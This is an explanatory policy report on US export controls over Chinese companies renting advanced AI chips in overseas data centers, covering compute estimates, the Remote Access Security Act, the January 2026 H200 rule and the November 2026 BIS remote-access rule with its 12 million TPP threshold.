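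Chinese firms also use rented chips to serve users outside China, as ByteDance planned to do with some of Aolani's chips. But a Chinese model can run abroad without a Chinese firm renting the chips. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind the US lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. The estimates of rented capacity are therefore a poor measure of how widely people use Chinese models.

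A country's total computing power matters even when a single company can gather enough chips to train one good model. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (RAND, 2025) argues that export controls affect individual training runs less than the AI industry as a whole. Total computing power limits how many experiments developers can try, how many customers they can serve and how many AI "workers" they can run at once.

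### How many copies a cluster can run

A model with a trillion one-byte weights, or parameters, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight B200s has about 1,440 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold one complete copy. The remaining 440 gigabytes or so are for the text and intermediate results of the requests in progress.

One copy can serve many people, because the chips process their requests together. How many depends on the following assumptions, of which all but the last come from ChinaTalk:

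- A B200 does the work of 2.5 H100s.
- One H100-equivalent processes 800,000 tokens an hour. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.
- A public service keeps its chips busy 55 percent of the time.
- A casual user needs 1,000 tokens a day, enough for a few short questions.
- An AI agent, which carries out long tasks by itself, uses 50 tokens a second without a break.

One server then processes:

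8 × 2.5 × 800,000 = 16 million tokens an hour

At 55 percent utilization, the server handles about 211 million tokens a day, enough for 211,000 casual users. If it runs only agents, at full capacity, it can run about 89 at once. The table scales these figures up to clusters of different sizes.

| B200s | Copies of the model | Casual users a day | Or agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 211,000 | 89 |
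| 400 | 50 | 10.6 million | 4,400 |
| 2,304 (as many chips as INF Tech's cluster) | 288 | 61 million | 25,600 |
| 36,000 (Aolani's plan) | 4,500 | 950 million | 400,000 |

Heavy business use takes far more capacity. According to ChinaTalk, about 200 organizations each use more than a trillion tokens a year from OpenAI. A customer at that level would need about 13 of these servers.

The number of copies is fairly reliable because it depends only on memory. The numbers of users and agents could be wrong by a factor of ten. ChinaTalk estimates that 300 million casual users need only about 1,000 H100-equivalents, which implies a processing rate about 16 times as high as the one used here. Smaller models might explain the difference. If agents read long documents, the same chips could support fewer of them.

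Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computing needed for inference, as the researcher Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026, but they still need enough memory for all their weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up 2,800 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. Two B200 servers could barely hold it, so in practice it would need three.

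### What this means for stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't have to train it. Suppose the trillion-parameter model took 10²⁶ operations to train. Running one copy on a B200 server for a year uses:

20 H100-equivalents × 8,760 hours = 175,200 H100-hours

Running a copy of the model for a year takes about 0.25 percent of the 69 million H100-hours that went into training it. Someone who steals the model also avoids the experiments and failed runs that come before a successful training run.

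A cluster far too small to train such a model could therefore make good use of a stolen copy. The 400 B200s would need eight years for the training run, but they could start with 50 copies and thousands of agents. Even a cluster limited to the 12 million TPP threshold in the November 2026 rule, or about 300 B200s, could run 37 copies.

But Chinese groups don't need foreign data centers to run the model. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese customers legally bought about 1.5 million H20s. Together these have the computing power of only 224,000 H100s, but two eight-chip H20 servers have enough memory for a copy of the model, so the whole stock could hold about 93,000 copies. The estimated million H100-equivalents abroad could hold about 51,000 copies if they were all B200s.

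Limits on renting chips abroad therefore can't stop a group in China that has stolen a model's weights from running the model. The limits can reduce how many copies the group runs and how fast, especially if, without rented chips, it would have to take chips away from paying customers. Preventing the theft matters more, because a few servers are enough for a small but damaging operation such as a series of cyberattacks.

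The reports and contract records on the clusters in Johor, Jakarta and Osaka contain no allegation that anyone ran stolen weights there. The closest public allegation is against Moonshot. Caijing reports that on July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's leading model on a large scale and said it had trained its own model on Nvidia GB300s in Thailand. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, doesn't require a copy of the other model's weights. China has rejected US accusations that its developers engage in malicious distillation, according to ServerNews.

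Even if Kratsios was right, Moonshot used the Thai cluster to train its own model, not to run a stolen one. There is no known case of anyone running stolen weights on rented chips, but this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what their customers run.

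## May 2025 to October 2026: the dispute in Washington over remote access

From May 2025 to October 2026, Chinese companies could rent US chips that they needed a license to buy, and policymakers in Washington disagreed about whether to allow it. BIS warned data centers about military uses but did not restrict ordinary commercial rentals. The House of Representatives voted to give BIS explicit power over remote access, but the bill stalled in the Senate. The week of the House vote, the Trump administration loosened controls on selling some chips to China itself.

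### The May 2025 policy statement

On May 13, 2025, the day it issued its guidance on Ascend chips, BIS also published a policy statement on US chips used to train AI models for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. The statement did not create a new license requirement. It explained how existing restrictions on helping with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence could apply to rented computing. BIS described three situations in which someone might need a license:

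- A supplier ships advanced chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train a model for such a company.
- A cloud provider that already has the chips starts using them for such training. BIS could treat this as an in-country transfer because the end use has changed.
- A US person provides services or other support for such training.

In each case a license was required only if the supplier, provider or US person also knew that the model was meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, or for an organization involved in them. Awareness of a high probability again counts as knowledge, and BIS can infer that awareness when someone deliberately avoids learning the facts.

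Aolani's rental of Nvidia servers to ByteDance shows why this left most deals untouched, and INF Tech is an even clearer case. Aolani knows that ByteDance is Chinese, so the deal meets the headquarters condition. But ByteDance mostly makes chatbots, video apps and recommendation systems. A Chinese intelligence agency might one day use one of its models, but that is far from a high probability that ByteDance is training the model for the agency. Aolani also has little chance of finding out, because cloud providers generally don't look at what their customers run, and the customer can take the finished weights elsewhere.

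The statement was also about training and did not address Chinese companies renting chips to run finished models for the public.

The statement would have given a data center reason to worry about a customer that openly worked for Chinese military intelligence, but it evidently did not deter the largest customers. Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia six months later, and ByteDance's plan for 36,000 chips became public in March 2026.

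### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS gets its powers over commercial exports from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes it to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The law does not mention using an item over a network.

BIS could still restrict some remote use indirectly. Tan notes that the agency can attach conditions to a chip's export, such as limits on who may use the chip remotely. But this doesn't work for chips sold within the United States, because they aren't exported, and BIS had set no such conditions for the many chips that went to Malaysia or Japan without a license.

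Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in April 2025 to fill this gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* adds remote access to the list of activities that the Commerce Department can regulate. It defines remote access by four elements:

- a foreign person uses an item that is subject to US jurisdiction;
- the person connects through a network, such as the internet or a cloud service;
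- the person is somewhere other than where the item is; and
- the Secretary of Commerce finds that such use may seriously endanger US security or foreign policy.

BIS would have to write regulations before the bill could block any rental. The department would have to keep two congressional committees informed about the risk, the method and the likely economic effects, but the committees could not veto the regulations. If BIS required a license, both the foreign user and the company providing access could face penalties for going without one. The definition includes negligent access, but the bill leaves the standard of proof for criminal cases unchanged.

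The definition in the text that the House passed refers simply to "a foreign person" and is not limited to particular countries. BIS could therefore require a license for use by a company in Germany or Singapore, as long as the Secretary found a serious risk. According to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Michael Baumgartner, a supporter, described the definition more narrowly to the House, saying that it covered foreign persons of concern from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The definition's breadth helps to explain why, as Tan reports, industry groups and foreign governments are wary of the bill.

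#### The votes

The House had passed an earlier version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The new bill cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee 51 to 0 and reached the floor on January 12, 2026. The House passed it 369 to 22 after almost 14 minutes of debate, with only Republicans voting against it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). None of the opponents spoke in the debate, so their reasons are not in the record.

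The bill's supporters disagreed about who was to blame for the gap. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, criticized President Trump for dropping the AI Diffusion Rule and said the rule had taken steps to prevent remote access by adversaries. Those steps covered only the training of the largest closed models at approved data centers, so most of the rentals in Southeast Asia would have remained legal.

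Senator David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, had introduced a companion bill on December 17, 2025, according to *Remote Access Security Act* on wtfvote.us. Both versions went to the Senate Banking Committee. The House bill was still there in August 2026, according to *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* on the bill tracker Policy Soup.

### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

Three days after the House vote, the Bureau of Industry and Security made it easier to sell some advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is within both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes per second, but the B200's TPP of about 36,000 is too high.

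The chip had to be already on sale in the United States, and the exporter had to certify that sales to China would not delay US orders or use up factory capacity needed for them. The aggregate TPP shipped to China and Macau cannot exceed 50 percent of the aggregate TPP shipped to US customers. For a single product, this limits the number of chips to half the number shipped to US customers.

The new policy applied only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. A chip made in Taiwan therefore had to pass through the United States, where an independent laboratory would test samples from the shipment. BIS kept the presumption of denial for reexports to China from third countries and for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

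The table shows the result for H200s in February 2026.

| Recipient | License policy | Conditions on remote users |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba in Hangzhou, supplied from the United States | Case by case | Yes |
| Alibaba in Hangzhou, supplied from Singapore | Presumption of denial | None set by the new rule |
| Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary | Presumption of denial | None set by the new rule |
| Singaporean company without a Chinese parent, renting to Alibaba | No license needed | None |

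Alibaba thus had a better chance of getting a license for H200s in China than in Singapore. The company in Singapore with no license had the most freedom to rent out its chips.

#### Conditions on remote use

The remote-access conditions for licensed chips required an exporter to give BIS a list of intended cloud customers who were located in, or whose ultimate parent was located in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela. Being on this list did not disqualify a customer. But the exporter had to confirm that nobody on the Entity List, and no military or military-intelligence user, would get remote access, and had to describe how the recipient would screen its customers.

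A recipient that rented out computing faced two more conditions. The recipient and its cloud customers could not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the license without BIS's approval. They also could not give a barred party remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips. Read literally, the condition on weights could prevent a customer from publishing its model for anyone to download, as Alibaba and DeepSeek often do.

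These conditions are hard to check. The exporter depends on the Chinese recipient for most of the information, and US officials can't easily inspect a data center in China. BIS said it would routinely confirm the certifications by any methods it considered appropriate, but did not explain how. It expected about 100 more license applications a year.

The January H200 rule nevertheless bears on the dispute over the act, because BIS did not need a new law to limit remote access through license conditions. Tan wrote in May 2026 that BIS had not historically used this power, but with the H200 rule it had begun to do so, at least for chips going to China. BIS could have written similar conditions for chips going to Malaysia if it had first required a license for them.

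### The case for leaving rental open

A Chinese company that rents a chip doesn't possess it, so it can't resell it, take it apart or hand it to the army, and the rent goes to the chip's owner. Tan puts US cloud companies' investment in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion, and Chinese customers help to pay for such projects.

This argument is strongest for Oracle, a US company that rents chips to ByteDance. It is weaker for Aolani, Datasection, Indosat and Megaspeed, which are not American. Nvidia earns money when it sells chips to these companies, but the foreign owner collects the rent and controls the hardware. According to Tan, supporters of restrictions also argue that Chinese developers can use US computing to match leading US models sooner and perhaps more cheaply, and then take customers from the companies that spent billions developing those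 models. Oracle's earnings from ByteDance may therefore come partly at the expense of US model developers.

#### Cutting off access later

A government can't take back a chip after allowing its export to China, but it may be able to stop a rental. Tan describes cloud controls as something the United States could use quickly if Chinese AI became more threatening. It can use them only once, so using them early would give up future leverage for a small immediate gain.

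The obvious reply is that ending a rental does not undo the training already done. The customer keeps the weights, which it can copy to China and run on other chips. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on 2,048 chips:

2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 1,361 hours, or 57 days

A government that wanted to stop such a run would have less than two months to notice it, decide what to do and get the data center to comply. If the data center were in Malaysia and had imported its chips without a license, US officials would also have no license conditions to enforce.

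The reply is only partly right, because a developer still needs computing after a training run to test ideas, train the next model and serve its users. Moonshot reportedly expected that losing overseas computing would double the time between its major releases, which suggests that even a late cutoff would slow future models, though it would not affect existing ones. Waiting therefore preserves some leverage, but less with every model that Chinese companies finish.

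Congress could pass the Remote Access Security Act without anyone losing remote access. Tan points out that the authority it grants would let the US government threaten restrictions in negotiations, even if BIS never wrote a rule imposing them.

#### Keeping Chinese demand on US technology

Nvidia argues that broad access to US computing ties foreign developers to US technology. Engineers who train models on Nvidia chips write their software for those chips, which makes it harder to switch to other chips. If Chinese companies lost access, they would have to put more money and effort into Huawei's chips, and Beijing might speed up its push for self-sufficiency.

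But Beijing is already pushing Chinese companies toward domestic chips, whether or not they can rent US ones. Its response to the offer of H200s was lukewarm, and Tan suggests remote access may be part of the reason. A company that can rent a Blackwell in Johor has less need for an H200 in Shanghai, so allowing rentals reduces what the US government can ask for in return for an export license. Chinese developers may well stay with Nvidia's software as long as they can rent its chips, but their use of it has not given Washington much influence over Chinese policy.

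Some analysts worry more about the host countries. Checking every customer costs money, and Tan notes that data centers might buy Chinese chips to avoid the checks. He expects colocation in Southeast Asia to grow 42 percent faster than in the rest of the world over the next five to seven years, so the choice of chips there matters. A large switch is unlikely in the short term because Chinese chips are in short supply.

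#### Intelligence and retaliation

Rentals may also help US intelligence agencies. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the US government can collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so it might learn what Chinese developers are training. Tan considers the value of this intelligence an open question. It is a weak reason to allow rentals from non-American companies such as Aolani. If intelligence were the main concern, it would make more sense to allow rentals only from US providers.

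China could also retaliate. After BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries in September 2025, China restricted rare earth exports, in response to both that rule and US tariffs. The two governments then suspended these measures for a year. The threat is credible because China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which the US defense industry needs. But the same threat applies to almost any new export control. Tan warns that China can use this leverage again at any moment. Not restricting rentals would remove one reason for China to retaliate, but China would still have the leverage.

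### The case for closing it

In the House debate, Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan argued for restrictions by saying "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." If the US government restricts a chip because of the models it can train, it makes little sense to let a company that can't buy the chip train those models on it over the internet.

Tan agrees that remote computing is more than enough for training the most advanced models, analyzing intelligence and meeting most commercial needs. Some military uses, such as autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions, require physical possession of the chips. But a company training a large language model gives up little by renting. The main risk is that it might not have the chips next year, and leases of five to seven years reduce that risk.

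Baumgartner gave examples of what he wanted to prevent: surveillance that undermines human rights, AI models that help with weapons of mass destruction or automated cyberattacks, and access to tools for offensive hacking. Tan reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries, though they may not all have obtained it. The large known rentals are by commercial companies. The argument for restricting those companies depends more on the difficulty of keeping a powerful commercial model out of military hands later than on what the companies do now.

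Opponents can reply that individual customers, such as INF Tech, often rent too little computing power to matter. But ByteDance's arrangements with Oracle and Aolani are far larger, so this is mainly an argument for exempting small customers from controls.

### What a workable control would need

Tan concludes that the United States will eventually have to restrict cloud access in some way if it continues to limit China's access to advanced AI. He is more concerned about how it would do so, because a badly designed control could do more harm than no control.

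The hardest problem is deciding whom to restrict. A rule for Chinese customers alone would require providers to find out who their customers really are. A Chinese company could use a shell company, disguise its internet address or divide its work among several data centers so that no provider saw the total. A rule for all foreign customers would be harder to evade in these ways, but US companies would lose a great deal of business and allies would be angry. Either way, providers would do most of the checking, since the Government Accountability Office has found that BIS is already stretched by its work on hardware.

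The rule would also have to exempt harmless services. Chinese companies use US cloud providers for video streaming, file storage and office software, none of which needs an H100. The rule could cover only chips that already need an export license. Tan also suggests starting with companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, auditing customers who use more than a set amount of computing, and having BIS examine only clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. A threshold makes the rule easier to enforce, but it gives customers a reason to stay just below it or split up their work.

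He also supports covering data centers in the United States and abroad together, as the Remote Access Security Act would. If BIS restricted only the foreign ones, Chinese companies could try to rent more chips in the United States.

### The defense bill and the other proposals

With the act stuck in committee, its supporters tried to attach it to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress almost always passes. In June 2026 more than 20 former officials, national security experts and leaders of advocacy groups asked congressional leaders to include the act and four other bills, according to FDD Action's *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions* (2026).

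Several of the bills under discussion that year were about China's access to chips, but most would have done little about rentals abroad:

| Bill | Main provision | Effect on rentals abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets BIS regulate use over a network | Large, if BIS writes rules |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Gives Congress a review of advanced chip exports, as for arms sales | Small, since it mainly concerns sales to China and other countries of concern |
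| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to verify that exported chips have not been diverted | None for a lawful rental, because the chip stays where it should be |
| MATCH Act | Aligns allies' controls on chipmaking equipment | None |
| Cloud Security Act | Lets cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse | Indirect, through better information |

The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to certify, before licensing the sale of less advanced AI chips, that the sale would not help unauthorized parties use the chips remotely, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026), the bill's lead sponsor in the Senate. The January rule sets similar conditions.

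Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act on June 26 (IANS, 2026, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*). A provider that earns millions of dollars from a Chinese customer would have little reason to report that customer voluntarily.

In July the Senate's defense bill was set to include the AI OVERWATCH, MATCH and Chip Security Acts, according to several unnamed sources cited in a news item on Sen. Jim Banks' website (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Tech*, 2026). The Remote Access Security Act was not among them. The Chinese embassy condemned the plan and warned of damage to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The House passed its own defense bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212 (Office of Rep. Mike Lawler, *Lawler Votes to Strengthen Military Readiness and Support for Servicemembers*,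 2026).

The two chambers were still reconciling their versions in early October, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Chip Security Act was still under negotiation on November 18, and Rehman expected the final text in December (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). It is unclear whether the final bill will include any of the Remote Access Security Act. If Congress does not pass that act by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

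By then BIS had acted on its own with the rule it announced on November 16. Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called it "an important step" in the committee's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

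## The US rule of November 2026

BIS announced its rule on remote access on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that provides a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau. They also need one to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is a US company. The rule is an interim final rule, so BIS can still revise it after public comment.

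### The license for data centers with Chinese customers

The main provision is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier needs a license if:

- the item is an advanced chip (3A090, except high-bandwidth memory), a computer containing such chips (4A090) or a related product, or the software and technology that go with them;
- the supplier is exporting it, reexporting it or transferring it within a foreign country; and
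- the supplier knows that the item is for a data center that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau.

BIS licenses the chips rather than their rental, and whether a license is required depends on who will use the chips remotely. Existing law already lets BIS regulate exports, reexports and transfers, which probably explains how it could act while the Remote Access Security Act was stalled in the Senate.

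The control covers both training and running advanced models. The May 2025 policy statement and the AI Diffusion Rule's limits on remote access dealt only with training.

The new section also covers indirect access, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A Japanese company that rents chips to a Tokyo intermediary, which then provides the computing to Tencent, is therefore in the same position as one that rents to Tencent directly. BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in China. The license requirement depends on where a company is headquartered, though, so Chinese ownership is a reason to ask more questions but does not by itself mean a license is required.

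BIS will review applications under section 744.24 case by case. That is more lenient than the presumption of denial that Alibaba faces if it tries to buy H100s for its own data center in Malaysia. A Malaysian company that wants to rent the same chips to Alibaba therefore has a better chance of getting a license, at least under the text of the rule.

#### No minimum US content

The EAR normally don't cover a foreign-made product if controlled US components make up only a small share of its value, but suppliers can't use that allowance under this rule. Morrison Foerster calls the control a "see-through" provision because a covered US-origin item remains controlled after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign-made product. A Malaysian company that builds US-origin accelerators into its own larger system therefore needs a license to supply that system to a data center serving Alibaba, even if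 the accelerators account for only 5 percent of the system's value.

### How low the threshold is

The H100 has a TPP of 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data center can therefore provide Chinese companies with 757 H100s and stay under the threshold, but not 758. The B200's TPP is about 36,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333.3

The rule counts total processing performance (TPP), which puts the limit at 333 B200s. Epoch AI's ratio of 2.5 H100s per B200 would put it at about 303.

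Almost every rental described in press reports is far above this threshold. INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwells in Jakarta have an aggregate TPP of about 83 million, nearly seven times the threshold, and five of its 32 racks would exceed it. At $40,000 each, 758 H100s cost about $30 million. The small-order exception in the AI Diffusion Rule allowed each buyer more than twice as much computing power every year.

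The 12 million threshold applies only to the computing that a data center provides to companies from D:5 countries and Macau. A large facility that rents them 200 H100s is under the threshold, however many chips it rents to others. Garcia Herrero writes that the low threshold covers almost any AI data center, but this is right only about size, since 334 B200s are enough to reach the threshold and need less than a megawatt of power.

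A company can still do useful work below the threshold. With 757 H100s, running as efficiently as DeepSeek's cluster, it could repeat the final training run for DeepSeek's V3:

2,788,000 GPU-hours ÷ 757 ≈ 3,683 hours, or 153 days

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 333 B200s more than ten years. Running a trained model, stolen or not, is easier, and the same chips could hold about 40 copies of a model with a trillion weights.

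#### Whether weaker chips count

Section 744.24 does not require a license for chips below the thresholds of entry 3A090, such as the H20. A data center in Japan that has only H20s could therefore rent any number of them to Alibaba without a license under this section.

It is less clear whether those chips count toward the 12 million when the data center also buys better ones. Suppose that it already rents Alibaba 4,500 H20s and orders 200 H100s for the same customer:

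4,500 × 2,368 = 10,656,000

200 × 15,832 = 3,166,400

If every chip counts, the total is 13.8 million and the supplier needs a license for the H100s. If only controlled chips count, the total is 3.2 million and it doesn't need one. Measuring in TPP doesn't settle which chips count, because TPP can be calculated for any chip. BIS says it wants to limit access to "significant volumes of advanced SI semiconductors", which suggests counting only controlled chips. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a presidential order has federal agencies use for AI.) But BIS also describes the threshold as a volume of computing power, which an H20 also provides. Until BIS explains, a data center is safest counting every chip.

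BIS also leaves unclear whether computing provided to different customers should be added together. It refers in one place to computing provided to "an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country, and in another to computing provided to "companies". If three unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 300 H100s in one building, none of them exceeds the threshold alone, but the 900 chips have an aggregate TPP of 14.2 million. Adding them together fits the purpose of the rule better, because otherwise a provider could serve any number of medium-sized Chinese customers without a license.

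#### Linked data centers

The 12 million figure applies to a single data center or to a group of "linked data centers", meaning networked facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link can be purely digital. A cloud region, in which several data centers work together, would usually fit that description. Several regions of one provider might also fit if the provider moves work freely among them. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

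This stops a provider from dividing one large cluster among three neighboring buildings, but it does less to stop a customer from dividing an order among unrelated providers. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten owners with unconnected data centers, and each owner would be under the threshold. Ten separate clusters are poor for training one very large model, but they are almost as good as a single cluster for answering users' questions or running AI agents.

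### Changes of use and existing customers

The license requirement can also apply to chips that have already arrived. For example, a Malaysian company might own 2,000 H100s and rent Alibaba 700 of them, which have an aggregate TPP of 11.1 million. If Alibaba rents another 100 in January 2027, the aggregate TPP of its rented chips rises to 12.7 million. The chips stay in the same racks, but the change of end use counts as a transfer. The company needs a license before it makes the change, even if it bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export.

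Data centers that were already above the threshold before November 19 have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue the service. An operator whose application is still pending at that point will miss the deadline, even if the delay is not its fault.

BIS says that operators who continue the service without a license will "face future export restrictions", but it does not say there that continuing is itself a violation. This may reflect a weakness in its legal position, because a data center that keeps serving the same customer with the same chips is not exporting or transferring anything. The threat is still serious for an owner who needs Nvidia's next generation of chips or spare parts for the current one, though less so for an owner who plans to run the existing machines until they wear out.

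Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate, conditional 30-day exemption.

### Commercial recommendation systems

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. The exemption helps ByteDance most. TikTok depends on such a system to choose videos, and Alibaba's shopping sites depend on one to suggest products.

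The exemption depends on what the chips are used for, which is hard for anyone outside the company to see. The same server can retrain TikTok's recommendations and train a chatbot on the same day. An owner relying on the exemption would have to trust ByteDance's description of how it uses the chips or start checking it. It is also unclear how the exemption applies to mixed clusters. If ByteDance uses 2,000 H100s for recommendations and 500 for language models, the sensible reading is that only the 500 count, which would keep the data center under the threshold. Morrison Foerster treats the exemption's interaction with the 90-day deadline as a question that needs separate analysis.

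### Licenses for five more countries

On November 19, the US began requiring suppliers to get a license before selling H100s to a Malaysian hospital or university, even if nobody in China will use the chips. The requirement covers shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, as well as sales within those countries. It applies regardless of the 12 million threshold. BIS chose the five countries because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

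Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the country license requirement. The supplier must report shipments to these companies to BIS. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) gives the interval as monthly. The exemption favors US cloud providers over local ones, because Microsoft can expand in Johor without a country license while its Malaysian competitors wait for theirs. US companies must still comply with section 744.24.

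### Chip factories

BIS also tightened the rules for foreign factories that make advanced chips, which affects the accelerators that Chinese companies design themselves. A factory must presume that certain advanced logic chips are data center accelerators in the top control tier, unless it can show otherwise through one of several routes. BIS has narrowed those routes for designers it has not approved or authorized, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

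According to Garcia Herrero, TSMC and Samsung therefore need a license to make chips designed in China or in the four Southeast Asian countries. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to design chips through a subsidiary in Singapore and have them made in Taiwan. The requirement doesn't affect chips designed in China and made at SMIC.

### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule and its control on weights

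BIS formally removed most of the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide license requirement for advanced chips. It restored the license requirements for D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries that the rule had replaced. It kept two parts of the rule, a license exception for manufacturing advanced chips and the worldwide scope of the direct-product provision.

The rule removes Entry 4E091, the control on model weights. BIS never enforced it, so its removal changes little in practice, but companies had been unsure for eighteen months which parts of the 2025 rule still applied.

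BIS therefore controls the machines more tightly than before but no longer has a specific control on the models trained on them. To keep a Chinese company from sending home a model trained in Johor, it has to write that limit into the license for the chips, much as it did in January 2026 for H200s going to China.

The 2025 rule would have set security standards for some foreign data centers storing controlled weights. Those standards are also gone, and the November rule's main provisions do not replace them.

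### Three operators under the rule

The table shows which of the two new requirements apply to an order of 1,000 H100s, with an aggregate TPP of 15.8 million, assuming that all the chips go to the named customers and none are for recommendation systems.

| Owner, place and users | License because of the country? | License under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba in Johor, for its own region | Yes | Apparently yes |
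| Malaysian company in Johor, local customers | Yes | No |
| Malaysian company in Johor, rented to Alibaba | Yes | Yes |
| US company in Johor, local customers | No | No |
| US company in Johor, rented to ByteDance | No | Yes |
| Japanese company in Osaka, rented to Tencent | No | Yes |
| US company in Virginia, rented to ByteDance | No | Apparently not |

#### An Alibaba-owned region

The rule changes least for Alibaba's own regions, because the headquarters test already covered H100s going to them.

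It is less clear how the rule affects chips already installed. If Alibaba's Singapore region had 2,404 or more A100s from before the 2023 rule, their aggregate TPP would exceed 12 million. They would presumably be providing computing "to or for" a Chinese company, Alibaba itself, and so need a license by February. There is no evidence that any Alibaba region abroad has that many. Alibaba can apparently keep using the H20s that it very probably offers in some regions, because they are not controlled items under section 744.24.

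#### A Malaysian landlord

When a colocation company has a Chinese tenant, the tenant's supplier needs the license for new accelerators. But when a data center's use changes, BIS places the duty on "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". That wording could cover the colocation company, which runs the building, or only the company that owns the servers in it. A careful colocation company will want to know what is in the tenant's racks and who uses it, though such companies have traditionally had little reason to ask.

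The rule's effect is clearer for companies such as Aolani that own servers and rent them out. Aolani's suppliers need a license on both grounds to sell it more chips for ByteDance in Malaysia. If Aolani's existing service to ByteDance exceeds the threshold, Aolani itself needs a license by February to continue it. Aolani has roughly $100 million of hardware, which would provide about three times the threshold if it consisted of H100s at $40,000 each.

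#### A US cloud provider

Oracle can import accelerators into Johor for its own use, or for most of its customers, without a country license, but using more than 757 H100s for ByteDance's language models requires a license under section 744.24. If the ByteDance-Oracle cluster near Johor has reached the size SemiAnalysis forecast, it is hundreds of times larger than that threshold, and the decision on that license could affect more computing power than all the smaller Malaysian cases combined.

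Oracle can buy chips for a data center in northern Virginia without an export taking place, so ByteDance can apparently still rent Nvidia's best chips there. Tan warned in May that controlling only foreign data centers could have this effect.

### Disputes over the rule

#### Whether earlier rentals were legal

Morrison Foerster objects to several of the rule's statements about earlier data center projects used remotely by Chinese companies. It calls BIS's claims about the legal status of those projects "significant but contestable".

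The reach of the 2023 headquarters test is unclear. BIS calls its new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and describes the existing one as covering chips supplied "for entities" headquartered in China. On a broad reading, the 2023 test already covered chips that a Malaysian company bought to fill a contract with ByteDance.

BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014, and its 2023 request for comments on regulating cloud customers, are strong evidence against that reading. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, US export controls did not prevent data centers from offering remote access before this rule. The 90-day period also makes little sense if the rentals were already illegal.

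Some deals could still have been illegal, for instance if the owner was a front for a Chinese company. The dispute matters to owners who apply for a license by February, because they have to tell BIS about arrangements that it might regard as past offenses.

#### Who wrote it

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

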